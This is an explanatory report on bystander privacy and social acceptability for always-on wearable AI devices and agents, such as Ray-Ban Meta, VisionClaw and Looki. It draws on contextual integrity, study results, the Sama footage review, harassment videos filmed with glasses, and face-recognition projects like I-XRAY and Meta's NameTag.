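# Bystander privacy and social acceptability of always-on wearable AI agents

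## Always-on wearables, wearers and bystanders

Wearable AI devices are ordinary-looking accessories, such as glasses, pendants or key rings, that contain cameras and microphones, with software that interprets what these sensors pick up. The *wearer* is the person who wears and controls the device. A *bystander* is anyone else the device can see or hear, including people talking with the wearer. *Bystander privacy* concerns what happens to information about these people, who did not choose the device and often cannot tell what it is doing. *Social acceptability* is the degree to which the wearer and others present consider it appropriate to use the device in company. A device's acceptability does not always reflect its effect on privacy. People may tolerate a device that exposes a lot about them because nobody has told them what it does, and they may resent one that stores nothing.

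Both concerns are older than current AI. Google Glass, a head-worn computer with a camera, drew a public backlash soon after its release in 2013. Since then the hardware has become small enough to fit in frames that pass for normal eyewear, and since about 2023 manufacturers have connected it to AI models that can describe a scene, summarise a conversation and, most recently, carry out tasks for the wearer.

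### The devices

A *lifelogging camera* is a worn camera that records daily life for later review and takes no action itself. The standard example is SenseCam, which Microsoft Research built in Cambridge in the early 2000s. It hung from a cord around the neck and took still pictures automatically, about every thirty seconds and also when its sensors registered a change, such as a jump in the light or the body heat of someone standing in front of it. It therefore photographed bystanders by design. Clinicians gave it to people with severe memory loss, who could go over the day's pictures with a relative.

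*Camera glasses* are ordinary-looking glasses with a built-in camera, with or without an AI assistant. The best-known pair, Ray-Ban Meta, comes from Meta and the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica and went on sale in September 2023. It has a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones, two speakers and no display, according to *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) reports that it costs around $250, takes photos and video, streams live to Instagram and answers spoken questions through Meta's assistant. Six of the twelve products that Yuan and colleagues compare have no display, so a person facing them sees a pair of glasses and perhaps a small lens. In March EssilorLuxottica (2026) announced two new Ray-Ban Meta styles that it calls "optical-first", meaning frames for people who need glasses anyway.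 Wearers who cannot see without the frames will find it hard to take them off when a bystander objects.

An *audio pendant* is a small microphone on a cord or clip. The Limitless Pendant, which an American start-up announced in 2024, recorded the wearer's conversations through the day so that software could turn them into searchable transcripts and summaries. The Friend pendant listens so that it can chat with its wearer. Glasses can also use *audio-only operation*, which means running an AI agent on the microphone with no camera input. In September 2026 Meta added smart glasses without a camera, which Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) presents as the company's answer to privacy concerns.

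A *wearable AI agent* is a body-worn system that perceives its surroundings and can carry out tasks such as searching, messaging or buying through other software. It does this through *tool calls*, which are an AI model's requests for other software to do something. If a wearer asks for a table at a restaurant across the street, the model might issue one call to search for the restaurant's name and another to submit a booking. Because software makes a device an agent, a software change can turn plain camera glasses into one. Researchers have already built agents on glasses, and Yuan and colleagues cite VisionClaw as an example.

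### Which products can act

Meta's glasses make up about four fifths of the market, so the situation in late 2026 depends mostly on them, and their software is changing. Heaney (2026), in *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent*, makes the usual distinction between a chatbot, which gives a response, and an agent, which can take actions. Meta launched such an agent, Muse, on phones and the web in late summer 2026. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported from the company's call with analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. Heaney reports that Muse has its own virtual computer in the cloud, with a web browser, a file store and a command line, which keep running when the user closes the app. It can write and run code, hand parts of a job to sub-agents and schedule work for later.

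At its September event, Meta said that its AI agent, Muse, would come to its glasses. *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the example of booking a flight while jogging. Meta also showed the Muse Charm, a keychain device for the same agent (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*).

Meta had announced the glasses, but at the end of September Heaney had no date for them beyond Meta's "soon". Veiga's October report gives the number of Muse accounts and does not mention glasses. In November *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) warned readers about Ray-Bans worn by someone behind them in the coffee queue, and described a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant, but no agent. The main rivals had not yet launched theirs. In October KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong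 eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* reported that Google was due to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026. Komando expected Samsung's pair, with a camera and Gemini built in, to reach American shops in mid-December.

So it is reasonable to assume that, in early December 2026, the camera glasses people already own mostly answer questions, while the agent that can run errands is on the wearer's phone. The glasses can also start a livestream, place a call or send a message, but the wearer has to ask for each action. With Muse, the user states a goal and the model works out which steps to take. If a software update brings that ability to the glasses, the frames could look the same to bystanders.

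### How many pairs

Published figures count pairs sold or shipped, so the number in use can only be lower. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) reported 2 million Ray-Ban Meta glasses sold since launch, and its *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reported more than 7 million AI glasses sold in 2025 alone. Omdia, a market research firm, put worldwide shipments of AI glasses in 2025 at 8.7 million, up 322 per cent, with 7.4 million of them Meta's, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026). It counted another 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, 3.4 million of them Meta's, according to EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026).

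Working back from Omdia's growth rate gives about 2 million pairs of AI glasses for 2024, which brings its total for January 2024 to June 2026 to roughly 15 million. At most that many camera glasses from those years were being worn by mid-2026, since some pairs go unused, some replaced an earlier pair, and "AI glasses" also includes models without cameras.

The smart glasses market is growing fast but unevenly. Ubrani's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) puts the growth of smart glasses in the first quarter of 2026 at 167 per cent over the same quarter of 2025. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter. KSL reported that sales growth of the Meta glasses had slowed by the third quarter. Omdia's figure of 4.2 million for the first half of 2026 was 127 per cent above the same period of 2025, which implies about 1.85 million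 for that period and nearly 7 million for the second half of 2025. The drop between the last two half-years may also be a sign of slowing growth, though Christmas buying probably explains much of it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection by the research firm IDC that yearly shipments of glasses without displays will roughly double between 2026 and 2030.

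A single company ships about four pairs in five, so its choices about indicator lights, storage and default settings determine what most bystanders of camera glasses are exposed to.

### What "always-on" means

A device is *always-on* when it senses continuously during a session, without a deliberate act by the wearer for each capture. SenseCam was always-on, but Ray-Ban Metas that take a photo at the press of a button are not. People can already buy always-on glasses that show live captions. According to EconoTimes, RayNeo's iO glasses turn nearby speech into text in front of the wearer's eyes, and when the session ends RayNeo saves a transcript that the wearer can review, share or have summarised. Liu Shanshan, who uses RayNeo glasses, lost her hearing at the age of three. She needs to read other people's speech, so the glasses are useful to her only because they capture bystanders.

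Engineers use the phrase more loosely. Yuan and colleagues describe glasses in which a small low-power chip monitors for wake words, which start the assistant, while the main processor sleeps. The microphone is on all day, but the assistant does nothing until the wearer says the wake words. Someone across the table can't tell this microphone from one that stores everything it picks up. A *recording indicator* is a light or sound meant to alert bystanders when a device is capturing. Meta's glasses have a small LED that glows while the camera records, but Collins mentions a restaurant owner who noticed it only midway through a conversation.

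### Three bystanders in a bakery

Suppose a man wearing camera glasses, with an always-on agent running, goes into a bakery at lunchtime. He orders at the counter, then sits by the window with a friend for half an hour. Everyone around him is a bystander, but their situations have little in common.

A woman walks past the window and is in the picture for two seconds. She doesn't know she was recorded, and she is gone before she could object. The device has captured only her face, the street and the time. How much that matters depends largely on *identification*, which means linking a face, voice or name to a particular person. Identification turns a picture of a woman in a green coat into a record that a named person was on that street at ten past one.

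The shop assistant stands a metre from the lens and has a queue to serve. He might notice the light, or he might take the frames for ordinary glasses. If he does notice, objecting means confronting a customer while on duty, perhaps against his manager's wishes. His name badge makes him easy to identify. He also meets far more wearers than the woman outside, because everyone who buys bread comes to his counter.

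The friend is in the best position to object, because she may have known about the glasses for months and he will probably take them off if she asks. She also has the most to lose, because the microphone picks up half an hour of her talk. Software can use that recording for *inference*, which means deriving facts about a person, such as mood, health or job, from what the device captured. She mentions a morning appointment, turns down coffee and sounds tired, and software could guess at a pregnancy she has not announced. Although she knows about the glasses, she may not know that the agent keeps notes, or that when the two of them agree to meet on Thursday, it will issue a tool call to send an invitation to her work address.

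Any protection has to account for these differences. Asking permission aloud works across a table but does nothing for the woman on the pavement. A sign on the bakery door would help the bakery assistant, if his employer agreed to put one up. The friend may also spend ten minutes talking about her sister. The sister is not a bystander, since the device can neither see nor hear her, but her affairs are now in the transcript.

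### Contextual integrity

The sister's case doesn't fit well with the common idea that privacy depends on where a person is. Collins notes that courts in the United States have long held that people can expect only limited privacy in public places. On that view, whatever people do or say in a bakery is open to anyone present. In 2004, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a different account called *contextual integrity*. Each setting has its own norms about what information goes where, and a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. A flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. The terms might be that the listener keeps it in confidence, that the person agreed, or that the law requires it.

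The table applies the five parts to one flow that a camera changes and one that it doesn't. Collins recounts a real example of the first. A Manhattan restaurant worker discovered that a customer had filmed him with Meta glasses and that the clip had passed two million views on TikTok. He had not noticed the filming, and he later stopped working front-of-house.

| Part of the flow | A customer watches a waiter work | The customer's glasses film the waiter, and the clip goes online | A friend asks for a photo of herself, by phone or by glasses |
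|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The waiter, by being there | The customer | The friend |
| Recipient | People in the room | Anyone with the app | The person she asked |
| Subject | The waiter | The waiter | The friend |
| Type of information | Face, voice, manner at work | The same | Her appearance that day |
| Terms of transmission | A passing glance, soon forgotten | A lasting copy, without his knowledge | Her own request |

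Under contextual integrity, the waiter's privacy was violated because the sender, the recipient and the terms all changed. Theories that consider only whether something was secret or whether the place was public would miss this, because his face was visible all along. The friend's photo was not a violation when it was taken. She asked for it, and none of the five parts depends on whether the camera is in a phone or in glasses, so the presence of a camera does not by itself cause the harm. But the flow can still change if the wearer then asks the glasses' AI a question about what is in front of him. Komando reports that Meta may keep that image, use it to train its models and let human reviewers look at it. The friend agreed to a picture for him, but the recipients would then include Meta and its contractors.

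The theory is hard to apply to devices this new because it judges a flow against existing norms, and nobody has settled norms for an agent that listens through lunch. Norms also change. If another 15 million people buy camera glasses, diners may come to expect filming, and on a crude reading of the theory the waiter would then have no complaint. Nissenbaum's answer is that breaking a norm creates only a presumption against the new flow, which must then be judged by whether it serves the purposes of the setting and is fair to the people in it. Liu's captions break the old norm that talk at a table leaves no written trace, but they easily pass this test because they let her take part in the conversation. Keeping the transcript afterwards needs a separate justification.

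## How an agent that acts differs from a camera that records

Researchers have built an agent much like that of the fictional man in the bakery. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that turns ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses into a wearable agent. The researchers tested it with volunteers in a laboratory and used it themselves in daily life. It already runs errands similar to booking a flight while jogging, the example Shanklin gave for Meta's Muse.

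### One request, step by step

In the paper's main example, the wearer holds up a product and asks the system to check its reviews and price and, if they look good, add it to an Amazon cart. The glasses' microphone picks up the request, and the camera films the product at 24 frames a second. Both streams go to an app on the wearer's phone. The app keeps about one frame a second, compresses it, splits the sound into tenth-of-a-second pieces, and sends everything to Gemini Live, a Google cloud model that takes in sound and images and replies in speech. The connection stays open for the whole session, so the model receives sound and frames even when the wearer isn't asking for anything.

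Gemini Live can identify the product, but it can't shop for it. Its instructions describe it as a voice interface with one tool, called *execute*, which it must use for every message, search or reminder and for any question about the past. So it calls *execute* with a plain-language description of the task. The phone app forwards the call to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that runs on the wearer's own Mac or on a rented server. OpenClaw has sub-agents for email, browsing, calendars, messaging, files and memory. The browsing sub-agent opens Amazon, searches for the product and adds it to the cart. OpenClaw then returns the result, and the wearer hears a spoken confirmation.

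OpenClaw also holds the system's long-term memory. Gemini Live has no access to earlier sessions, but OpenClaw stores notes, logs and past conversations as searchable text. One of the four people who lived with the system loaded years of Google, Facebook, ChatGPT and Evernote records into it, so it could answer questions such as "When did I meet him for the first time?"

The model works directly on sound instead of a transcript, which makes replies faster and preserves tone of voice, including the bystander's. The app also captures video before the wearer asks for anything. At one frame a second, the friend in the bakery would appear in up to 1,800 frames over her half hour, and the app would send them all to Google's model even if the man never asked a question. Liu and colleagues write that the wearer's privacy was less of a worry than they expected, because all the data stays under the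 user's control. That is a generous description of a stream that runs through Google's cloud, and the wearer's control does not protect the friend.

### What the two studies measured

In the laboratory, twelve volunteers each did four tasks with three different setups, using fresh materials each time. One setup was VisionClaw. Another was OpenClaw on a phone, which could act but had no camera, so volunteers had to type or dictate what was in front of them. The third setup was a pair of glasses running Gemini Live alone, which could see and answer but not act, so volunteers finished each task by hand on a phone. The table gives the average time and the number of volunteers who succeeded.

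| Task | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses that only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a paper receipt into a note | 102 s, 7 of 12 | 128 s, 12 of 12 | 149 s, 12 of 12 |
| Draft an email to a paper's first author | 106 s, 10 of 12 | 131 s, 8 of 12 | 216 s, 12 of 12 |
| Find a book's rating and put it in a cart if high | 93 s, 12 of 12 | 101 s, 11 of 12 | 89 s, 11 of 12 |
| Control a smart light bulb | 41 s, 12 of 12 | 32 s, 12 of 12 | 86 s, 12 of 12 |

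The four tasks together took 342 seconds with VisionClaw, 392 with the phone agent and 541 with the answering glasses, which fits the paper's main result that VisionClaw was 13 to 37 per cent faster. But VisionClaw was slower than the phone agent on the light bulb task and slightly slower than the answering glasses on the book task. Its speed advantage was statistically significant only against the answering glasses, and only on the email and light bulb tasks.

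Volunteers were slowest and most accurate when they worked by hand, succeeding 98 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent with the phone agent and 85 per cent with VisionClaw. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between these rates, but twelve people are too few to rule out a gap of that size. Five of VisionClaw's seven failures involved the receipt, because the camera struggled with small print. A misread receipt puts a wrong total in someone's notes, but misreading the shop assistant's name badge could attach another man's history to him.

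For the second study, four of the authors wore the system in February and March 2026 while they commuted, worked, cooked, shopped and socialised. They made 555 spoken requests in 118 sessions, over 55 person-days of use. The sessions totalled 25.8 hours, or about 28 minutes per person per day, so the system was "always-on" during sessions, not all day. The median reply took 12.2 seconds. Requests triggered 3.2 tool runs on average; 29 per cent triggered four or more, and one triggered 27. Only 39 per cent of requests used the camera. Looking things up was the most common use, at 30 per cent, followed by shopping, saving, communicating, recalling and controlling devices.

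Neither study examined bystanders. The laboratory tasks involved receipts, papers, books and a light bulb. The logs from the second study contain the wearers' commands, the tool calls, the responses and the times, and the paper reports no interviews with anyone the four authors met. Liu and colleagues used themselves as subjects partly because they thought the privacy concerns raised by continuous capture were best managed within the research team, but the people around them in shops and on campus were outside that team.

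The examples still involve other people. During a casual conversation, one participant decided it was worth keeping and told the system to "save this conversation to memory". The system already had the audio, and the other speaker could not have agreed beforehand because the participant decided to keep it after the words were spoken. Another request, "Tell me more about the person I am meeting next", led the system to check the calendar and search the web. While walking across campus, one participant looked up a colleague named in an email, including the colleague's citations, doctoral adviser, publications and grant history, and then saved a summary. In these last two cases the name came from a calendar or an email. The paper reports no one using VisionClaw to identify a stranger by face, although other people have connected camera glasses to face search.

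### Between the camera and the agent

Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart-glasses research, express what such a system does as a function. Simplified a little, it is

(*y*, *s′*, *α*) = *F*(*o*, *s*, *q*)

Here *o* is what the sensors have picked up over the last few moments, *s* is what the system has in memory, and *q* is what the wearer wants, whether the wearer stated it or the system inferred it. The outputs are *y*, the feedback to the wearer; *s′*, the updated memory; and *α*, any action, such as a tool call. A lifelogging camera stores *o* and leaves the rest to a person. Camera glasses that answer questions produce *y*, while VisionClaw produces *y*, *s′* and *α*.

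Zhang and colleagues define the designer's goal as maximising the expected usefulness of the three outputs while keeping delay, energy use, heat, privacy risk and social disruption each below a limit. Their measure of usefulness has no separate term for bystanders. Bystanders count, if at all, through the limits on privacy risk and social disruption, both of which seem hard to quantify.

The next table sets out the practical differences.

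| | Lifelogging camera (SenseCam) | Camera glasses that answer questions (Ray-Ban Meta) | Wearable agent (VisionClaw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks at the data, and when | The wearer or a relative, later, if they get round to it | An AI model, when the wearer asks; perhaps human reviewers afterwards | An AI model, throughout the session |
| What the software infers | Nothing | An answer to the wearer's question | Whatever the request calls for, sometimes by combining the camera, email, the web and old notes |
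| What leaves the device | Nothing, until the wearer copies the pictures | The image or sound that goes with the question | All the sound and about one frame a second, plus whatever the agent sends to websites and contacts |
| What happens in the world | Nothing | The wearer hears an answer | Messages, searches, calendar entries, filled carts, saved notes |
| Whether anyone can undo it | The wearer can delete the pictures | The wearer can ignore a bad answer, but the company may keep the image | The wearer can empty a cart or delete a note, but can't make someone forget a message |

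The Looki L1, a 32-gram camera worn on clothes or as a pendant, falls between the first column and the last. It went on sale in August 2025 for $199 and had sold nearly 10,000 units by January 2026, according to *半年融两轮，Looki再获数亿元融资，这款AI吊坠相机要冲击10万销量* (2026) on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网.

Accounts differ on how the device decides what to film. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026), a study of online comments about the device, describes a "Story Mode" that films when it detects a meaningful change in the surroundings or the wearer's activity. Looki, the manufacturer, says Story Mode takes short clips at intervals of 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes, and Gadget Review's *Looki Unveils 'Proactive' AI Camera That Captures Important Moments Automatically* gives the same intervals. Another of Looki's pages describes an "AI Mode" that picks out highlights by itself. The company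 may have changed the software or only the name. Looki's specifications list a five-second clip every minute for about nine hours, which makes 540 clips, or 45 minutes of video, and the friend in the bakery would be in about thirty of those clips.

SenseCam also took pictures automatically. What's new in the Looki is the software, which turns clips into daily summaries, edited videos and comic strips, and builds an archive that the wearer can search with ordinary questions. Looki's suggested questions include "How was my mood today?" and "Who did I spend the most time with this week?" To answer the second, the software must tell the wearer's companions apart and keep track of each of them over several days. In the terms of the formula, the Looki produces feedback and a lasting memory. It also reminds wearers to take a break when they have been sitting too long. But it doesn't write to anybody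 or buy anything, so its mistakes mostly affect the wearer, who might, for example, get a comic strip with the wrong friend in it. They can affect other people when the wearer uses the archive against them, as some commenters hoped to do in arguments with their partners.

According to Looki's *AI Wearable Privacy and Data Security*, clips stay on the device until the wearer chooses to upload them for analysis, the company deletes the cloud copy after 24 hours, and a filter stops footage from places such as bathrooms from reaching the cloud. Some of the company's other statements are hard to reconcile with this. Its product page says that the device processes everything locally with "no cloud needed", but the FAQ on the same page credits Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Gadget Review found the details of the filter vague. Wearers may also be moving from choosing each upload to giving standing permission.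 RFID世界网 reported in July 2026 that wearers used to upload material by hand to get a comic, and that a newer feature delivers results with almost no effort from them. Looki's chief executive, Sun Yang, presented this as the attraction, saying that the user does nothing and finds a surprise the next day.

The wearer can review, keep or delete clips, but a friend who appears in thirty of them cannot. The software may summarise those clips before even the wearer has seen them. For the friend, the useful part of Looki's design is the lights and sounds that signal recording, provided she knows what they mean.

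### The argument that acting is different

Near the end of their paper, Liu and colleagues briefly contrast lifelogging cameras, which are passive, with VisionClaw, which can act on what it sees. They see a meaningful difference between a bystander suspecting that someone "might be recording me" and suspecting that the person's AI "might be identifying and searching me". They suggest that the second may be a qualitatively different perception that needs its own study. They don't develop this conjecture about what bystanders think, and neither of their studies tested it. Whether the exposure itself differs is a separate question, and the argument that it does rests on three premises.

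Going through a recording used to take human effort. A camera that takes a picture every thirty seconds produces about 1,400 in a twelve-hour day, and somebody had to look at them. Most strangers in most lifelogs were probably safe because nobody looked through the pictures. This holds well for worn cameras but badly for some others, since photo apps and some security systems have grouped faces automatically for years.

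The second premise is that an agent removes this effort. The walk across campus is good evidence for it, since the wearer needed only a few spoken sentences to run a chain of searches that would otherwise have required sitting at a desk. The Looki's summaries are better evidence, because they arrive without the wearer asking or even being curious. But agents still make errors, and one participant in the VisionClaw deployment compared giving the agent a command to a "lottery".

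The third premise is that the result can affect the bystander during the encounter. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change as a shift from reviewing content afterwards to making inferences in real time, which can turn bystanders into live sources of data before they know it. If the man in the bakery learns within twelve seconds, from a voice in his ear, that his friend has just lost her job, he may treat her differently before she mentions it, and she won't know why.

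This is the weakest of the three premises at present. VisionClaw responds only to speech, so a wearer who asks "who is this?" across a table reveals the question to the person it concerns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that having to start each exchange explicitly makes the system awkward in public and in conversation. Wearers may not always have to speak aloud, however. Yuan and colleagues describe EchoSpeech, which uses acoustic sensors on a pair of glasses to recognise words the wearer mouths silently.

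### "A phone can already do this"

Anyone can take a photo with a phone and type a name into a search engine. An agent in a pair of glasses searches the same web and finds the same pages, such as a friend's grant history, which was public before the glasses existed.

The laboratory results support this objection more than Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Compared with the answering glasses, VisionClaw saved about 200 seconds and the phone agent, which had no camera, saved about 150. Most of the reduction in effort comes from having an agent, whatever device it runs on, so anyone worried about easy searches should worry about phones as well.

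The glasses still differ from phones in some ways. Wang and colleagues compare phones, headsets and camera glasses on how easily bystanders can tell that someone is capturing them, how much AI processing happens at that moment, and how clear the shared expectations are. Camera glasses come out worst on all three. Other people can see someone raise a phone and object. A phone also captures nothing until its owner decides to use it, whereas the participant who saved the casual conversation decided to do so afterwards. A phone left recording in a pocket could do the same, but most people would consider that secretly recording their friends.

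Making searches easier can also change who gets searched. People will spend ten minutes looking up a landlord or a blind date. Hardly anyone would do that for a shop assistant, but some might if they could ask an agent in one sentence. Four researchers' logs aren't enough to estimate how many would, so this is worth studying.

### "The wearer still decides"

The other objection is that a person remains in charge. VisionClaw acts only when its wearer speaks. MIRA's *Welcome to Your Second Brain*, the product page for camera-free glasses, advertises an agent that will send emails and book rides once the wearer confirms the task. If something goes wrong, there is somebody to blame, as with a camera.

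The wearer is responsible for what the agent does but has less control over it than that suggests. The wearer sets a goal, and the software determines the steps. Someone who asks for a briefing before a meeting doesn't pick the websites the agent uses, and may not know what it writes to memory afterwards. Once the wearer starts a session, the device streams to the cloud continuously without any further decision from them.

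The wearer also checks the wrong things, from the bystander's point of view. The four authors were happy to delegate low-stakes tasks, but they used a screen to verify purchases and emails to important contacts, where a mistake could lose them money or embarrass them. A mistake in searching for a colleague or saving what a friend said wouldn't hurt the wearer, so these actions count as low-stakes and go unchecked. A confirmation button would have the same problem, because the wearer would press it but the bystander could be harmed.

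Developers also want the wearer to decide less. Yuan and colleagues review prototypes that try to detect when the wearer needs help before the wearer asks. Liu and colleagues list saving important information in the background as a possible next step for VisionClaw. Gao and colleagues distinguish relevance, which an inference may establish, from permission, which needs a separate basis. Even if a system becomes very good at guessing what its wearer would like to know about the friend, that doesn't give it the friend's permission.

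### Degree and kind

Much of the difference is one of degree. SenseCam photographed strangers automatically twenty years ago, and search engines made people easy to look up long before they were connected to glasses. An agent does both faster, with less effort and with less for bystanders to notice. That can still matter a great deal, because the effort required was the main thing protecting people nobody had a strong reason to look up.

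An agent differs in kind from a camera when its output directly changes something in another person's life. A recording harms a bystander only if someone then does something with it, such as posting it or showing it to her boss. When the agent in the bakery sends an invitation to the friend's work address, her calendar changes without anyone doing anything more, and her colleagues may be able to see the change while she is still at the table.

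An agent can also store false claims about people and use them later, whereas a photo may be blurred or misleading but contains no claims about who anyone is. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wearer can retry a wrong answer, but a false memory or an unauthorised purchase can affect other people long afterwards. If the man's agent records that his friend is pregnant when she is only tired, the error may shape reminders, messages and gift suggestions for months, and she can't correct a note she doesn't know about. The Looki already poses this risk because it builds a lasting memory, even though it never contacts anyone.

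By this standard, the pair of thoughts that Liu and colleagues contrast doesn't quite capture their point, because a determined person with a phone could already do the identifying and searching. A sharper contrast with "that person might be recording me" would be "that person's AI might be writing to my office".

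## What a wearable agent can do to people nearby

The best-documented harms to bystanders don't require an agent. Men have secretly filmed women with camera glasses and posted the clips, and contractors have watched intimate footage from people's homes. The evidence about identifying bystanders comes mainly from a student demonstration and a feature that Meta built and then deleted. The evidence about agents that take actions comes mainly from the four VisionClaw researchers who used their own system. Some of this imbalance exists only because the software is new, so the amount of evidence for each harm is a poor guide to how serious it could become.

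### Footage that reaches strangers

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, published interviews with workers at Sama, a Nairobi company that Meta paid to label footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to train its AI. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, the footage showed people having sex, using the toilet, undressing and handling bank details. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, quotes one worker's guess that the people in the videos had no idea, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

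Gioino also describes a pair of glasses that was left on a bedside table and filmed the wearer's partner. The partner had never consented, whereas a wearer who films a bathroom by accident has at least chosen the glasses and accepted the terms.

Meta told reporters that it sometimes uses contractors to review what users share with Meta AI, after filtering the data to protect privacy. Gioino says this applies to users who opted in to sharing data for AI training, but Meta's later statement to Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, was broader: "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data". In either case, the wearer makes the choice, and the partner has no setting to change.

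Hong reports that the plaintiffs in a class action against Meta widened their case on 31 August to include people who never owned Meta's glasses. The plaintiffs argue that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded still hasn't agreed to the recording being stored or to people overseas inspecting it. They also allege that reviewers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's filtering. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

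The argument about consent is good whatever happens to the lawsuit. A bystander who says yes, like the friend who asked for a photo of herself, agrees to share their data with one recipient, but others receive it too.

The workers' accounts show that such footage reached them, but not how much there was or how many of the people in it were bystanders. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the investigation, saying that Sama didn't meet its standards, and Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. In September, Meta still described human or automated review as normal practice, so changing contractors probably did little to protect the people filmed.

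An always-on agent would make this kind of accident more likely. A wearer of today's Ray-Ban Metas usually has to start a recording or ask the assistant something before the glasses capture any footage. VisionClaw streams for as long as a session lasts, so a wearer who forgets that it is running could walk into a changing room and capture the people inside.

### Women filmed for an audience

Researchers at the University of Sydney have been analysing 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 linked to pick-up artist communities, where men trade techniques for approaching women. Men wearing camera glasses approach women, try to get their phone numbers or Instagram handles, and then post the first-person footage. They filmed some of the women at work, at the gym or on the beach in swimwear.

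*Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (University of Sydney, 2026) reports early findings in which researchers classified about 60 per cent of the interactions in a subset of covertly filmed videos as potential harassment. Many of the women filmed were visibly uneasy or trying to get away. In about 43 per cent of the videos analysed, the women received abusive comments online, and some commenters published the women's personal details.

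These percentages apply only to pick-up videos, which the researchers sought out, and not to glasses owners in general. The university's announcement doesn't give the size of the covert subset, and the researchers judged "potential harassment" from edited footage. But the genre extends beyond a few accounts. *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, cites a BBC investigation from January that found dozens of male influencers secretly filming women with Ray-Ban Metas.

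The women filmed through the glasses first have to deal with a man who won't accept a refusal, and some are then harmed again by exposure to an audience they didn't know about. The glasses don't warn them of recording as a raised phone would, and a wearer can also cover the recording light.

Milica Stilinovic, one of the researchers, says the men prefer to ask for an Instagram handle because it seems less pushy than asking for a phone number. But it exposes the woman to far more people. She can block one caller, whereas thousands of strangers watching the video may be able to work out her handle, and from there her name and location, without any face recognition. Platforms are unlikely to remove the videos because their moderation systems look for nudity, threats and open abuse, and a covertly filmed chat on a beach looks like an ordinary conversation.

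AI plays almost no part in these cases, since the men choose the targets, edit the clips and post them. An agent could take over the editing and posting, which would let one man produce more videos, but the harm to each woman would be much the same.

### Putting a name to a face

In 2024 Kashif Hoda was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man said he recognised him and mentioned his work. The doors closed before Hoda could ask who the man was. A month later, Hoda found the explanation for the encounter in a viral video (WBUR, 2025).

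Two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a project called I-XRAY that connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to existing online services so that the wearer could look at a stranger and get their name. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reports that I-XRAY also found home addresses, phone numbers and family members, and that the students tried it on people who didn't know about it. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* describes the students' video, in which they greet apparent strangers by name, talk about the strangers' work and mention places where they might have met before.

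Hoda may have lost some peace of mind, but nothing else. Still, the stranger seemed to know him, and people tell acquaintances things they wouldn't tell strangers. A swindler could pose as an acquaintance in the same way, using a relative's name to be convincing. Revealing a home address is even more dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner, because he or a friend of his could find her home after seeing her once in a shop.

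The demonstration showed that two students could build such a system in 2024 with glasses anyone could buy. It is much weaker evidence of how reliable the system was, because a demonstration video shows a selection of the attempts that worked. Nguyen and Ardayfio wanted to raise awareness and did not release their code. According to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, they instead documented how people can remove themselves from the databases the system used. This advice helps only people who hear of it and follow it before they meet a wearer, and there may be other databases that list them.

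### NameTag

Meta has built something similar. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (4 June 2026) reported that the Meta AI app, which wearers need for the glasses' main features, contained an unreleased face-recognition system known internally as NameTag. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and it had contained the first components of the system since January. Two outside security researchers examined the app and reproduced the main findings. Meta had never switched the system on, so we can only infer from the code what it would have done.

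One AI model would find the faces in the picture from the glasses, another would crop them, and a third would turn each into a *faceprint*, a string of numbers that represents a face. The app would then compare the faceprint with those stored on the wearer's phone. If it found a match, it would alert the wearer that it had recognised someone. If not, it would save the cropped picture and the faceprint in a folder labelled "pending". Text in a May version of the app called the feature "Connections" and invited wearers to "remember the people you met".

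Meta disputed how WIRED presented the findings. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the findings were "merely evidence" of exploration, that nothing had shipped to consumers, and that Meta was not building a central face database. WIRED reported in a follow-up that Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, dismissed questions about how the feature worked, saying "the feature does not exist". On 5 June, Meta released a new version of the app with almost all of the face-recognition code removed. It denied that the timing was related to WIRED's article, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

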